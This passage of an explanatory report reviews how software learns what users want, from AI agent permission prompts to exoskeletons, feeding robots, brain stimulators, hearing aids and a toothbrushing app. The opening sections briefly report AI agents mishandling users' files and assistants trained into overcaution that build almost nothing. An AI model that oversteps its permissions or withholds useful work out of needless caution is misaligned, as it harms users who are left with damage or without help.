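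The fall from 17 to 5 percent suggests that each question, besides taking time to answer, makes the user less careful with later ones. Many users eventually stop reading requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the cases. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the command would do. Some users faced hundreds of requests per session.

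Approvals are poor evidence of what users want. Software workers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests out of habit or under time pressure. A system that treated each approval as a preference would infer that they wanted it to act on its own more often, and would then ask them less.

Asking users fewer, larger questions seems to work better. Anthropic found that users reject 39 percent of the plans its agent presents, compared with 3 percent of its individual requests. The system can also let the agent act freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where it can do little damage. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that this cut requests by 84 percent, but points out that a sandbox protects users only if someone has configured it correctly. Standing permissions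 also reduce the number of questions, but *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes that a permission set in advance may not fit a later situation.

### Whose preference is the default?

If the system neither acts nor asks, the user gets the default, which someone else has usually chosen. Horvitz and his colleagues chose LookOut's default values, though users could change them, and hearing-aid manufacturers choose the settings their devices start with. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default on several of its plans from asking for approval to the automated check. Users who had set their own default kept it, but anyone who had never looked at the setting got the company's choice.

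A conservative default can harm the user, for example by leaving a patient in pain. The example leaves out this harm because it sets the value of doing nothing at 0. If going without a wanted action has a value of −10 for the user, asking becomes worthwhile at p = 0.1 instead of 0.2.

Even when inaction carries no penalty, the default can suit a minority badly. Suppose 15 of 100 users want some adjustment. With p = 0.15, the system does nothing under the rule, because asking everyone would carry a penalty of 200 and bring a benefit of 150. By the second use, the benefit of the same questions would have reached 300. But a system that considers one use at a time never asks, and those 15 users go without the adjustment for as long as they own the device. They may not know it exists, so they don't complain, and the system never detects its error.

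The Minecraft experiments show how training can make an assistant too cautious. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried a standard training method that gave the assistant a point for each correct block and took one away for each wrong block. Most of its early guesses were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Another assistant acted only when it was confident of what the player would do next. It did little harm but built only about 2 percent of the house, while the assistant that planned under uncertainty built 26 percent.

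The best argument for caution is that a wrong action can do lasting harm, while a user who misses a benefit today can still have it tomorrow. A steady default is also predictable, so users can learn to work around it, and it doesn't subject them to experiments they didn't choose. These arguments are strong when the harm is serious and users can easily request the action themselves, as LookOut's users could by clicking an icon.

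They are much weaker when the harm is small and the user can't tell what they are missing. Someone who has never felt a different stimulation frequency has no reason to request one. Caution then protects the operator from complaints more than it protects the user, and nobody records the user's loss. A better default for such devices would last only a limited time, after which the system would offer a safe alternative and let the user compare the two.

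## What have trials of assistive robots found?

In the exoskeleton trials below, people found a setting they liked after about 9 to 21 minutes of walking. The researchers learned much less about how unpleasant those minutes were, and the participants were healthy adults who would not depend on the device. Most trials with people who have severe impairments have used robots that feed them or fetch things. Those trials suggest that giving feedback can itself be a heavy burden.

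### What a tuning session involves

In the trial by Ramella and colleagues, each wearer made twelve comparisons, which required 24 exposures. The researchers then tested each person's final setting against altered versions of it. Most people chose their own, but four did not when the researchers changed how quickly the push built up. Those four may not have cared about that feature, or twelve answers may have been too few to learn their preference.

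The software also scored each setting as a weighted sum of its six numbers, so it treats a wearer who likes an early push as liking a still earlier one even more. It can't represent someone whose favourite lies in the middle of a range. This may partly explain why all eight ended up near the early edge for one of the timings.

Liu and colleagues asked five people, who had all used the hip exoskeleton before, to make 20 comparisons each between two settings, for a total of 40 exposures per person. Sessions averaged 20.6 minutes, including a few test comparisons at the end, in which participants chose the learned setting over a random one 90.7 percent of the time. The researchers ran the procedure at three walking speeds, so each person had at least 120 exposures.

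The random settings give a rough idea of how much extra effort a bad trial takes. In two participants, peak muscle activity was about 19 percent higher with random settings than with the learned one at a slow walk, and 23 percent higher at a moderate walk. In the trial by Ramella and colleagues, the settings people rejected tended to resist their leg movements more than the ones they chose. Healthy people in their twenties can easily make that extra effort for 20 seconds.

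Neither team measured discomfort. Ramella and colleagues set peak torque between 5 and 8 newton metres, and Liu and colleagues kept every setting inside a region they had already marked as safe. Their results therefore apply to learning within narrow limits.

### When the wearer chooses the trials

In both of those trials, software decided what the wearer would try next. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026) left that decision to the wearer. Eleven healthy people, with an average age of 23 and no experience of exoskeletons, walked on a treadmill in a hip exoskeleton. They used a handheld remote with a thumbstick to change four timings: when the push peaked in each direction, and when it switched between directions. A monitor showed the current pattern and the one they were preparing, and the assistance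 didn't change until they clicked.

The researchers fixed the peak torque at 12 newton metres, about 17 percent of what the hip itself produces when it extends in normal walking. They asked participants to find a setting they preferred that made walking easier, to try the whole range and to take at least five to ten steps in each setting. Participants stopped when they were satisfied, which took 16.2 minutes at most. One person raced through 111 settings at about 6 seconds each, while the others tried between 16 and 36. (The researchers lost one participant's record of the settings tried.)

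| Trial | Healthy participants | Who chose the settings | Exposures per person | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramella and colleagues | 8 | Software | 24 | About 9 minutes |
| Liu and colleagues | 5 | Software | 40 per walking speed | 20.6 minutes per session |
| Schäfer and colleagues | 11 | Wearer | 30.5 (median) | 10.9 minutes |

Schäfer and colleagues point out that their method took a quarter as long as an earlier one that tuned only two numbers. But the earlier method estimated energy use from the wearer's breathing, which is slow. The table suggests that most of the time saved comes from relying on the wearer's judgement, whoever chooses the settings. The comparison is rough because no trial here had the same people tune a device both ways.

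Having the remote control more clearly changes the wearer's experience of the search. Wearers can leave a bad setting at once, and the shortest time anyone spent on a setting was 2 seconds. In 97.5 percent of cases, participants changed only one timing at a time, usually by about 4 percent of a stride, so each setting felt much like the last. SafeOpt moves outward from known safe settings in a similar way, but the wearers took these small steps without being told to.

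However, cautious searchers can miss settings they would have preferred. All participants began from the same setting, and some explored a timing in only one direction from there, so they never tried the other side. Participants also had to plan the search themselves while walking. Schäfer and colleagues recommend that software guide the search in future. Such a system would explore more thoroughly, and it would keep the main protection if the wearer could still cut any trial short.

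With their chosen settings, participants used 16.6 percent less energy than when they walked with the motors off. The researchers estimate that they used 13.1 percent less than they would have without the device. Liu and colleagues measured savings of about 15 percent compared with the device switched off and 9 to 13 percent compared with not wearing it, but in only two or three people. On an outdoor route, the saving compared with not wearing the device fell to 4.5 percent.

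These figures measure the benefit of powered assistance without separating out how much of it came from tuning. Schäfer and colleagues shifted each timing by up to 8 percent of a stride away from the wearer's favourite and found no significant change in energy use. People's favourite timings differed by as much as 22.5 percent of a stride, so a single standard setting would have been more than 8 percent off for some of them. But nobody measured energy use at the common starting setting. None of the three teams compared the tuned setting with a well-chosen standard one, a comparison wearers would need to decide whether the search was worth the trouble.

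Choosing the setting also didn't make people feel in control of the device. Participants rated statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movements of the exoskeleton", and their answers were converted to a score from 0 to 1. The average was 0.80 with the motors off and 0.49 with the setting they had chosen, although one person's score went up. Since everyone chose their own setting, we can't tell from this experiment whether they would have felt even less in control if software had chosen it. They also had little time to get used to the device. In an earlier experiment with a machine that helped people reach for things, correct help lowered a similar score by only 0.08.

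### Reusing answers from other speeds and loads

A setting that feels right at one speed may feel wrong at another, so Liu and colleagues repeated the search at each speed. Baek and colleagues examined whether answers given at one speed could shorten the search at the next. In one trial, six healthy adults each tried 101 settings of an ankle exoskeleton at each of three walking speeds, for a total of 303 exposures per person. In another, six people, three of whom had also done the ankle trial, tried an elbow exoskeleton while lifting weights. They each had 26 exposures in each of five conditions, which differed in the weight lifted and in how much they had exercised beforehand.

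The researchers used all of a person's answers to map how much that person liked every setting in each condition. They then checked how well software could reproduce this map from only a few of the answers:

| Five exposures per condition | Ankle | Elbow |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the full map, learning each condition separately | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Correlation with the full map, sharing across conditions | 0.72 | 0.53 |
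| Exposures that separate learning would need to match sharing | 7.9 | 6.0 |
| Exposures saved by sharing | 37% | 17% |

Over a whole session, that would spare the wearer about nine of 24 exposures for the ankle and five of 30 for the elbow. At 20 exposures per condition, the advantage had almost disappeared for the ankle and reversed slightly for the elbow, so sharing helps most when the wearer can manage only a short session. Baek and colleagues calculated these results afterwards from recorded answers, so no participant was spared any exposures, and a better map doesn't guarantee fewer bad trials.

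Sharing can mislead because the software assumes that a setting feels similar under similar conditions. Suppose there are three evenly spaced speeds. With the assumption that Baek and colleagues used in their simulations, the similarity between neighbouring speeds is about 0.61. Take the same simple model of untried settings as before, in which values below 0 are harmful. If the wearer rates a setting 2 at the slow speed, the model's estimate for the same setting at the medium speed rises to

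2 × 0.61 = 1.2,

and the chance it gives that the setting is harmful there falls from 50 percent to about 6 percent. The wearer hasn't tried it at that speed. If their tastes at the two speeds are really unrelated, the chance is still 50 percent.

In simulations where preferences under different conditions had little or nothing in common, sharing produced less accurate maps and worse final settings than separate learning. The effect was milder in the elbow trial. When the researchers pooled all of a person's answers as if the weight and the earlier exercise made no difference, the correlation with the full map was only about 0.39, lower than with no sharing. But the full map is an estimate, and the pooled software was slightly better at predicting answers it hadn't been given. With so few exposures, it is hard to tell which method serves the wearer best.

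Baek and colleagues also suggest that bad trials may change what people want. Some ankle participants may have come to dislike strong pushes in general after feeling badly timed ones. If so, a bad trial harms the user twice, first through the mistimed push and again when the software learns the new dislike and offers weaker help than the user would otherwise have enjoyed.

### Asking people with paralysis

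In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) studied how ten adults with partial or complete paralysis and limited use of their arms wanted a kitchen robot to behave around them, including how fast it should move, how often it should announce what it was doing and how far away it should stay. Participants watched videos of the robot fetching things for a meal, so a bad setting could not hurt them. They then gave their preferences in three ways.

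A questionnaire took about 4 minutes, and free comments, spoken or typed, took about 6. In the third method, participants compared pairs of settings, and covering them all required 153 comparisons. The researchers stopped this after 30 minutes, when participants had completed 41 on average and were severely fatigued. One person who went straight from the comparisons to the free comments was still so tired that commenting was an effort too.

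Shankar and colleagues used a method that asks about every pair, and at that pace all 153 comparisons would have taken nearly two hours. The software of Ramella and colleagues picks informative pairs and stops after 12, which would have taken these participants about 9 minutes. Shankar and colleagues argue that even selective methods ask too much of people with severe impairments, but they didn't test one.

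A language model infers the need behind each comment from the comment itself, the user's medical background and the stage of the task, then writes rules for the robot. If a user dislikes having the robot close beside them, for instance, the rule might be to keep a greater distance whenever it approaches from the side. A single comment can therefore determine how the robot behaves in many situations, whereas a comparison covers only two settings. The system produces ten versions of the rules, and a second language model picks the one with the fewest logical faults.

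Three occupational therapists judged that the rules were safe and matched what users had asked for, and the participants mostly approved of them. But nobody tested the rules on a robot. The researchers also couldn't check whether comments lead to better settings than comparisons, because participants were too tired to finish the comparisons. If the language model misread a remark, the user might discover the mistake only when the robot came too close.

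People can judge a robot's speed or distance from a video, but not the push of an exoskeleton, so this method would not remove the need for physical trials. It also suits people who can speak or type easily. For someone who selects letters one at a time, a long comment could be as tiring as a set of comparisons. The questionnaire was faster still and caused only slightly more strain. When there are only three things to adjust, a simple list of choices may be enough.

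### Robots that feed people

At every bite, a feeding robot has to decide whether to act or ask the user. In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020) used a robot to feed pieces of fruit to ten people with mobility impairments. In one version, the user chose how the fork speared the fruit, when it approached and at what angle it offered the food. In others, the robot made one of these decisions itself.

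Participants had no clear preference for the more automated versions. Eight more people, who watched videos instead, seemed to lean towards the least automation when they expected frequent errors, but the differences weren't statistically significant. With so few participants, the trial could easily have missed a moderate preference either way. The result would also make sense if, on average, people found answering the robot about as burdensome as its mistakes. Someone who finds every button press exhausting might still want much more automation than the others.

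Users may also mind a mistake more when the robot makes it than when they make it themselves. *Cyber Human Interaction* (2022), a review, describes a small study in which patients preferred to control an assistive robot by hand, even though this took more effort. Their satisfaction hardly depended on performance when they were in control, but it was very sensitive to errors the robot made on its own. If so, counting errors would underestimate the burden of automation on the user.

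Robots can avoid asking by watching the diner. The system in *WAFFLE* (2025) uses wearable sensors to detect chewing and offers the next bite when the chewing subsides. The researchers compared it with a timer and with a robot that waited for an open mouth:

| Found the timing appropriate, out of 15 | Timer | Open mouth | Wearable sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating alone | 8 | 15 | 15 |
| Eating in company | 13 | 11 | 13 |

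Two people with motor impairments later tried the sensors and also found the timing appropriate. When other people were present, though, the sensors did no better than the timer. An open mouth is a less reliable signal in company because people also open their mouths to talk.

*FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) lets users correct such problems themselves. One user with a spinal cord injury had the robot respond only to a mouth held open for a long time, so that talking wouldn't set it off. Users describe the change they want in ordinary language, and a language model edits the robot's program to match. The model can make only certain kinds of edit, and software checks each one for safety.

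Before building the system, the researchers interviewed 21 people who need help with eating. The interviewees wanted to be able to adjust a robot from meal to meal, because their energy varies during the day and their conditions change over time. A preference the robot learns at breakfast may therefore be wrong by dinner, and the user may have to go through some of the learning again.

Two people then used the robot at home over five days, for three meals each. They needed little help from the researchers, reported a low mental workload and felt more in control of their meals than with a human carer. Both were co-authors who had helped to develop the system. The University of Washington's *assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025) describes a similar pair of studies. In the first, six people with motor impairments ate a meal in a cafeteria, office or conference room. In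 the second, one of the six, who was also a co-author, used the robot at home for ten meals over five days. These tests show that personalised feeding robots can work in a home when the user knows them well. A new user would probably make more mistakes and need more help.

### The people who would depend on these devices

A feeding robot can serve people with severe impairments well once someone has set it up. In *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019), eight people with motor impairments tried a robot that fed them yogurt, and it succeeded in 99 of 100 attempts. They rated its comfort at 4.75 out of 5, compared with 2.88 for their current way of being fed. Researchers have barely tested devices that learn by trying different settings on people with such impairments.

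Results from healthy volunteers may not carry over to people with impairments. In the yogurt trial, eating time differed significantly between these eight participants and three able-bodied ones. *Learning Sequential Acquisition Policies for Robot-Assisted Feeding* (2023) reports that three people with mobility impairments rated a robot that picks up spaghetti lower than people without impairments did, on both its practicality and their willingness to use it again. These samples are tiny, but they are a reason to doubt that what healthy volunteers find acceptable is acceptable to everyone.

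Fatigue is the best-documented difference. Participants with paralysis were exhausted after only watching videos and answering questions for half an hour. Liu and colleagues' schedule takes more than an hour of walking to cover three speeds, and even their young participants needed regular breaks. Tired users also answer less reliably, so the software needs more answers from them.

A user with a severe impairment may also be unable to stop a bad trial quickly. In the study by Schäfer and colleagues, wearers could escape a setting by moving their thumb, which someone with a weak hand after a stroke might not manage. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used voice control, which required users to say a wake word, then a set phrase, then the instruction. The single failure in the yogurt trial occurred when a participant pressed the stop button by accident. An accidental stop does little harm, but a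 person who presses the button by mistake may also miss it when they need to stop the robot.

Researchers make up for this by supervising the robot. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an operator sit next to it, ready to stop it, and also limited its force and set a protected zone around the user's face. In a home, a carer would have to supervise the robot, or it would run unsupervised. Supervising three sessions of the length that Liu and colleagues report would take a carer over an hour, and the carer would have to do it again whenever the user's condition changed enough to require new settings.

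Bhattacharjee (2019), in *A Community-Centered Design Framework for Robot-Assisted Feeding Systems*, drew on work with five potential users and five carers in an assisted-living community, and on interviews with 15 experts. The framework treats feeding as a service that depends on relationships between people. These relationships matter when a robot is learning, because users care about what their carers go through. Kashyap, Morkute and Alves-Oliveira (2026), in *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service*, note that people with disabilities sometimes avoid eating out, partly because they feel like a burden on the carer who feeds them. One of their six participants often doesn't eat when she goes to a restaurant with friends, and takes the food home. Someone in her position might well accept a mediocre robot setting to spare a carer another round of trials, and the software would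 record that she was satisfied.

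## What has been found with medical devices, health apps and treatment decisions?

Many people live with a medical device that someone has to tune to them by trial and error. In deep brain stimulation, a treatment for Parkinson's disease and some other conditions, electrodes in the brain deliver pulses that relieve symptoms such as stiffness and tremor. After the operation, a clinician adjusts the strength, length and frequency of the pulses and chooses which contacts on the electrodes deliver them. *Semi-automated approaches to optimize deep brain stimulation parameters in Parkinson's disease* (Louie, Petrucci and colleagues, 2021) reports that this can take 50 hours or more and still leave a large share of the possible settings untested.

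### What two brain-stimulation patients preferred

Louie and colleagues tried to speed up the search for the best frequency in two patients. Their algorithm searched for the frequency that made the patient's forearm least rigid. After each new setting, they also asked the patient whether it felt better than the previous one, taking both symptoms and side effects into account. They used the answers afterwards to estimate how much each patient liked each frequency, not to choose the next one to test.

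| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency in everyday use | 125 Hz | 150 Hz |
| Frequency with the least rigidity | 155 Hz | 185 Hz |
| Frequency the patient liked best | 70 Hz | 89 Hz |

The highest tolerable frequency for patient 1 was 155 hertz (pulses per second), and the highest tested for patient 2 was 185. Both patients preferred frequencies between about 70 and 110 hertz, the lowest that gave around 80 percent of the greatest relief. If the algorithm had controlled the devices, both would have received more than twice the frequency they liked best. More measurements of rigidity wouldn't have corrected this, because the algorithm was right about rigidity and its only error was leaving out whatever else the patient wanted. Louie and colleagues suspect that higher frequencies had side effects, such as changes in mood or less fluent speech, that a patient notices more easily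 than an examiner.

Supplying the data was hard on the patients. They took no Parkinson's medication for at least 16 hours before each visit, and the researchers switched the stimulator off for an hour before the first measurement. At the first visit, the researchers tested frequencies from 10 to 185 hertz in steps of 5, in scrambled order, to get results they could check the algorithm against. Each frequency took about five minutes, including four for the stimulation to take effect and 25 seconds in which a machine turned the patient's forearm back and forth and measured the resistance. Patient 2 went through all 36 frequencies and patient 1 through 30, in about four hours. Frequencies above 80 hertz worked better for both, so roughly 75 minutes of that visit went on settings that gave less relief.

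The second visit, months later, took about two and a half hours. Each patient tried four fixed frequencies and then eight chosen by the algorithm, which gave 12 measurements and 11 comparisons. This was far fewer trials, but Louie and colleagues found that spacing the trials evenly would have worked about as well. They expect the algorithm to have a clearer advantage when there are several numbers to tune.

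A specialist in movement disorders entered every frequency, watched for side effects and could stop the stimulation. Louie and colleagues knew of no automatic way to detect side effects, so the algorithm depended on the specialist for safety. The algorithm also had an upper limit on frequency, but that limit was found at the first visit, when patient 1 became uncomfortable.

Two patients are too few to show how common such a gap between symptom relief and preference is, or how large it usually is. Each patient's favourite frequency was estimated from 11 answers about frequencies the algorithm had picked for another purpose. The patients judged each frequency after about five minutes, without medication, and with the pulse strength fixed at a level clinicians had paired with a higher frequency. The trial didn't test whether they would still like 70 or 89 hertz after a month at home.

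Later work has not filled this gap. Gülke, Juárez Paz and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple input algorithm-guided Deep Brain stimulation-programming for Parkinson’s disease patients*, had an algorithm suggest settings, but it scored them using sensor readings and clinicians' assessments, not patients' preferences. *Efficacy and safety of single-trajectory posterior subthalamic area and subthalamic nucleus* comes closer to letting patients decide. Six patients with tremor took three stimulation programs home and switched between them over two months, keeping each for at least a week. They could also adjust the strength within limits the clinicians had set. Five chose the program that stimulated two brain areas together, and one preferred a single area. A week of ordinary life tests a setting much better than five minutes in a laboratory, but a patient may have to spend that week with a program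 that suits them badly.

The search is slower still for psychiatric conditions. Nagrale, Yousefi and colleagues (2023) write in *In silico development and validation of Bayesian methods* that weeks pass between changes of setting and that noisy self-reports are the only guide. At two weeks per setting, the 12 measurements of Louie and colleagues' second visit would take nearly six months. Nagrale and colleagues propose measuring how strongly a setting engages a particular brain circuit, which would take seconds or minutes. This could spare patients months of poor settings, but a measure of circuit activity could miss what the patient cares about, just as the measure of rigidity did. Lampert, Baker and colleagues (2025) report in *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* that clinicians still mostly adjust stimulators based on what patients tell them.

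### How many comparisons a hearing aid needs

Comparisons are much less of a burden with hearing aids, because a user can hear two settings in half a minute and a bad one does no lasting harm. Fitting normally starts with a formula that uses hearing test results to set the amplification at each pitch. In comparison-based fitting, the user then listens to the same recording processed in two ways, picks one, and repeats this with other pairs.

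Tasnim, Ni and colleagues (2024) report in *A Review of Machine Learning Approaches for the Personalization of Amplification* that researchers have used the method for nearly half a century and that nearly half of hearing-aid users are not satisfied with their fitting. In one small trial they review, software used comparisons to learn how strongly to compress the range between soft and loud sounds for each of ten people. The participants preferred the result to the standard setting and understood words in noise just as well.

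The setting people prefer depends on what they are asked about. In another trial in the review, 20 people were evenly divided between two settings overall, but they favoured one for understanding speech and the other for comfort. A system that asked only about comfort would have learned that preference correctly but could still have left its users struggling to follow conversations.

*Preferred Strength of Noise Reduction for Normally Hearing and Hearing-Impaired Listeners* (Houben, Reinten and colleagues, 2023) measured how many answers a single feature requires. Noise reduction turns the sound down where it is mostly noise, but at high strength it also distorts speech. Thirty people, 20 of them with hearing loss, compared ten strengths. Each person heard every pair twice in each order, which made 180 comparisons and took about an hour and a half. Two more people gave up early because they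 couldn't hear any difference.

Six of the 30 people wanted no noise reduction. The other 24 formed two groups, one wanting a medium amount and the other a lot. People with more hearing loss tended to want more, but each of the three groups included at least one person from the category with the greatest loss. A hearing test therefore can't determine the right strength for an individual.

The researchers then drew random subsets of each person's answers to see how few were needed to place that person in the right group. For most people who wanted none or a lot, 10 to 20 answers were almost always enough. Houben and colleagues suggest using about 15 in clinics, which would take 5 to 10 minutes. But for five of the thirty people, the subsets gave the right group less than half the time. Houben and colleagues recommend the medium setting whenever the answers are inconclusive. Most of the five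 wanted a medium amount, so this fallback would suit most people who are hard to place, provided the software detects that it hasn't placed them.

Few users get even 15 comparisons. Anderson, Arehart and Souza surveyed 251 American audiologists for *Survey of Current Practice in the Fitting and Fine-Tuning*. According to Houben and colleagues, 58 percent of those surveyed used the manufacturer's default for noise reduction and 38 percent relied on their own expertise. The survey doesn't show how many users ended up with the wrong setting, and the default may suit many of them. Skipping the comparisons saves the clinic a few minutes, but any user the default doesn't suit has to listen through it all day.

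Defaults can also be cautious. In *Characteristics of Older Adults Seeking Hearing Aids for the First Time*, about 94 percent of 146,304 fitted ears in mainland China started with less amplification than the formula prescribes. That gives new users time to get used to louder sound, but someone who never returns for an adjustment may keep missing quiet speech.

Users don't always fix a poor setting, even when they can. Picou, Branscome and colleagues (2026), in *Do Adolescent Hearing Aid Users Prefer Digital Noise Reduction to Be Activated?*, studied 15 hearing-aid users aged 10 to 17. In blind comparisons in a noisy laboratory, 80 percent preferred an advanced form of noise reduction switched on. At home they could control it with a phone app, but they seldom did, and on average they left the feature off even in situations they considered difficult. Software that learned from their adjustments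 at home would have had very little data and might have inferred that they didn't want the feature. Picou and colleagues suggest that clinicians could switch it on by default and give users the app to change it.

### A toothbrushing app that learns when to send a prompt

A health app can learn from many people at once, and each wrong decision does little harm. Oralytics is an app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles, each of whom took part for 70 days. An electric toothbrush recorded how they brushed. Twice a day, before the patient's usual brushing times, the software decided whether to send a message to the patient's phone, which came to 140 decisions per person and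 about 11,000 in all. If a decision was wrong, the patient got a pointless message or missed a useful one.

The software estimates the benefit of a prompt from the time of day, the person's brushing over the past week, the number of prompts they have recently received and whether they opened the app the day before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a prompt seems to add 4 seconds of good brushing, with a standard deviation of 8. The chance that it helps at all is then

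Φ(4/8) = Φ(0.5) = 0.69.

Thompson's rule from 1933 would send the prompt with a probability of 69 percent. Oralytics uses a smoother version of this rule. It uses an S-shaped curve to convert each plausible value of the benefit into a probability, so that a large benefit counts for more than a tiny one, and then averages the results. A small change in the estimates changes the probability only slightly, which makes the trial easier to replicate. The software then decides at random, with that probability, whether to send the prompt.

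It updated its estimates every Sunday morning, so if a patient began to ignore prompts on a Monday, the estimates could not reflect this until the following Sunday. The patient's latest brushing and app use still affected each day's decisions.

All patients shared one set of estimates, because 140 decisions provide little information about one person. About five people joined every two weeks, so later patients benefited from what the software had learned from earlier ones, like the free riders in the models of Jung and colleagues. For the first few patients, the software had to rely on what its designers already knew. According to *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions*, this included findings from an earlier study that tracked the brushing of 32 people for 28 days.

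Trella and colleagues later simulated the trial, using simulated people based on the 72 participants with usable data, to test whether pooling had helped. Good brushing averaged 69.7 seconds with pooling and 69.4 seconds with separate learning for each person. At the 25th percentile, it was about 43.0 seconds either way. They conclude that pooling was the right choice, but the average gain was only 0.3 seconds, and there was no sign in the simulation that the people who brushed worst benefited.

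The researchers also checked whether the software had really learned anything. For each of 16 situations, they simulated the trial 500 times in a world where prompts made no difference in that situation, then compared the results with the real trial. The software's growing confidence that a prompt would help was more than chance could explain on evenings when the patient had brushed poorly that week, had received few prompts and hadn't opened the app the day before. It also learned that prompts were ineffective on mornings when the patient had been brushing well, had received many prompts and had just used the app. It seemed to have learned that prompts helped in another morning situation, with poor brushing and many prompts, but this was probably chance.

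The software learns when a prompt works, which is only partly a matter of preference. It tries to increase seconds of good brushing, adjusting for each prompt's effect on later behaviour. If messages annoy someone into brushing longer, the software counts them as a success. It can detect annoyance only if the person brushes less or stops opening the app.

Before the trial, the patients did state one preference, their usual brushing times for mornings and evenings on weekdays and at weekends, and the system kept those times throughout. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026), which uses data from the same trial, points out that people's habits can drift away from the times they gave. Patients brushed in only 56.4 percent of the time windows. The software could choose whether to send a prompt but not when, so someone whose working hours changed might get a well-chosen prompt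 at the wrong time.

### What happened when the app failed

The designers of Oralytics had prepared three fallbacks, and they needed all of them:

| Failure | Fallback | People affected |
|---|---|---|
| The learning software went down, twice, for two days each time | Use the last schedule saved on the phone | 23 and 24 |
| The software couldn't read its own database, on three occasions | Decide each prompt with a 50 percent chance | 1, 1 and 5 |
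| Data about app use was missing, on eight days | Store the incomplete data but don't learn from it | 1 on each day |

The software created the saved schedule by deciding every morning on prompts for all of a patient's remaining days. But the phone downloaded the new schedule only when the patient opened the app, so patients who had stopped opening it kept getting prompts from an old schedule. This happened even though the software had found that prompts could help people who hadn't used the app, among others.

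The fallbacks didn't catch every problem. Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) report in *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* that early in the trial, staff noticed that very few patients had any prompts scheduled. The learning software was working correctly, but another program had sent some patients blank schedules because it hadn't waited long enough to collect everyone's. Engineers fixed the fault on the next business day.

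The same paper describes a worse mistake in MiWaves, an app that aims to reduce cannabis use among young adults. On the first day, staff removed some fraudulent participants, but the learning software did not register the change and gave one person the decision meant for another. The engineers corrected this within a day.

Mixing up users does little harm when the worst outcome is an unsuitable message, but in a system that sets drug doses, it would give one patient another patient's dose. Deciding at random is acceptable only when every option is harmless, so a brain stimulator would instead need to fall back on a setting that already suits the patient.

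Everyone in the first Oralytics trial used the app, so the trial can't show whether patients do better with it than with ordinary advice. A second trial should answer that question. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Personalized Digital Coaching for Oral Hygiene Adherence* describes a plan to randomly assign 230 adults to ordinary instruction, either alone or with the app's coaching, and follow their brushing for 19 weeks. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors* lists a start date of January 2026 and a completion date of September 2027, so the results are still to come.

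### Treatments that patients value differently

The designers of Oralytics decided that brushing was the outcome that mattered, and Louie and colleagues' algorithm was likewise designed around rigidity. Software that helps people choose a treatment can instead ask them which outcomes matter to them. Asking is less important for a drug such as warfarin, where the main question is the dose, than for the many treatments that improve one part of a patient's life but worsen another.

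Suppose that treatment 1 relieves a symptom in 80 percent of patients but leaves 30 percent with lasting fatigue. Treatment 2 relieves it in 60 percent and causes fatigue in 5 percent. If relief is worth 10 to a patient and fatigue is as bad as losing c, the expected values are

treatment 1: 8 − 0.3c

treatment 2: 6 − 0.05c.

The two treatments are equally good when c is 8. A patient with c = 4 should choose treatment 1, which is worth 6.8 to them, over treatment 2, which is worth 5.8. A patient with c = 12 should choose treatment 2, which is worth 5.4 to them, over treatment 1, which is worth 4.4. Software that gave both patients the average weight of 8 would rate the treatments as equally good, although each patient would be clearly better off with one of them.

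Asking patients for c, how much they would mind lasting fatigue, is far easier on them than having them try both treatments. But a patient who has never had lasting fatigue may misjudge it, as a first-time exoskeleton wearer may misjudge an unfamiliar gait. If they say 4 and the true value is 12, they will have chosen the wrong treatment. Because the side effect is lasting, discovering the mistake won't help them, though it may help the next patient if someone records it.

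### Patients who cannot answer

A patient who is unconscious or has severe dementia can't say how much different outcomes matter to them, so doctors usually ask a relative what the patient would have wanted. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed studies that compared patients' own answers about hypothetical treatments with the guesses of the people who would decide for them. The guesses matched the patients' answers 68 percent of the time.

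Some ethicists have proposed a patient preference predictor, software that would estimate a patient's wishes from the known wishes of people of similar age, sex and background. Critics reply that this fails to respect the patient as an individual, even if it is more accurate on average. Sharadin (2018), in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, argues that anyone who objects to a court relying on statistics alone should also worry about relying on them in treatment decisions.

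Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) try to answer this objection in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. They propose further training a language model on material from the patient, such as earlier treatment decisions. They argue that this is technically feasible and that the model's predictions would reflect the patient's own values and reasons better than predictions based on data about other people.

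How well this works depends on the records a patient has left. Most people have written little about ventilators or feeding tubes, and what they wrote when healthy may not match what they would want once ill. For a patient who left few records, the model would have to rely on what people in general want, and the original objection would apply again. But relatives face some of the same difficulties, and grief and exhaustion can influence what they say. They are wrong about a third of the time, so a predictor could be quite unreliable and still be more accurate than they are.

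The lack of feedback is a bigger problem in actual use than in comparisons of accuracy, because researchers can test a predictor on people who are able to answer, but nobody can check it on the patient it is for. An exoskeleton wearer who dislikes a gait can reject it. If a predictor wrongly indicates that a patient would refuse treatment, and the doctors withhold it, the patient may die and nobody will learn of the error. The hospital may also record the decision as the patient's own wish. A later version trained on those records would then count the error as a correct prediction.

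While they are still well, people could provide the missing feedback by checking the predictor's answers and correcting the wrong ones, but they could also just write down what they want.

### Having doctors check the first cases

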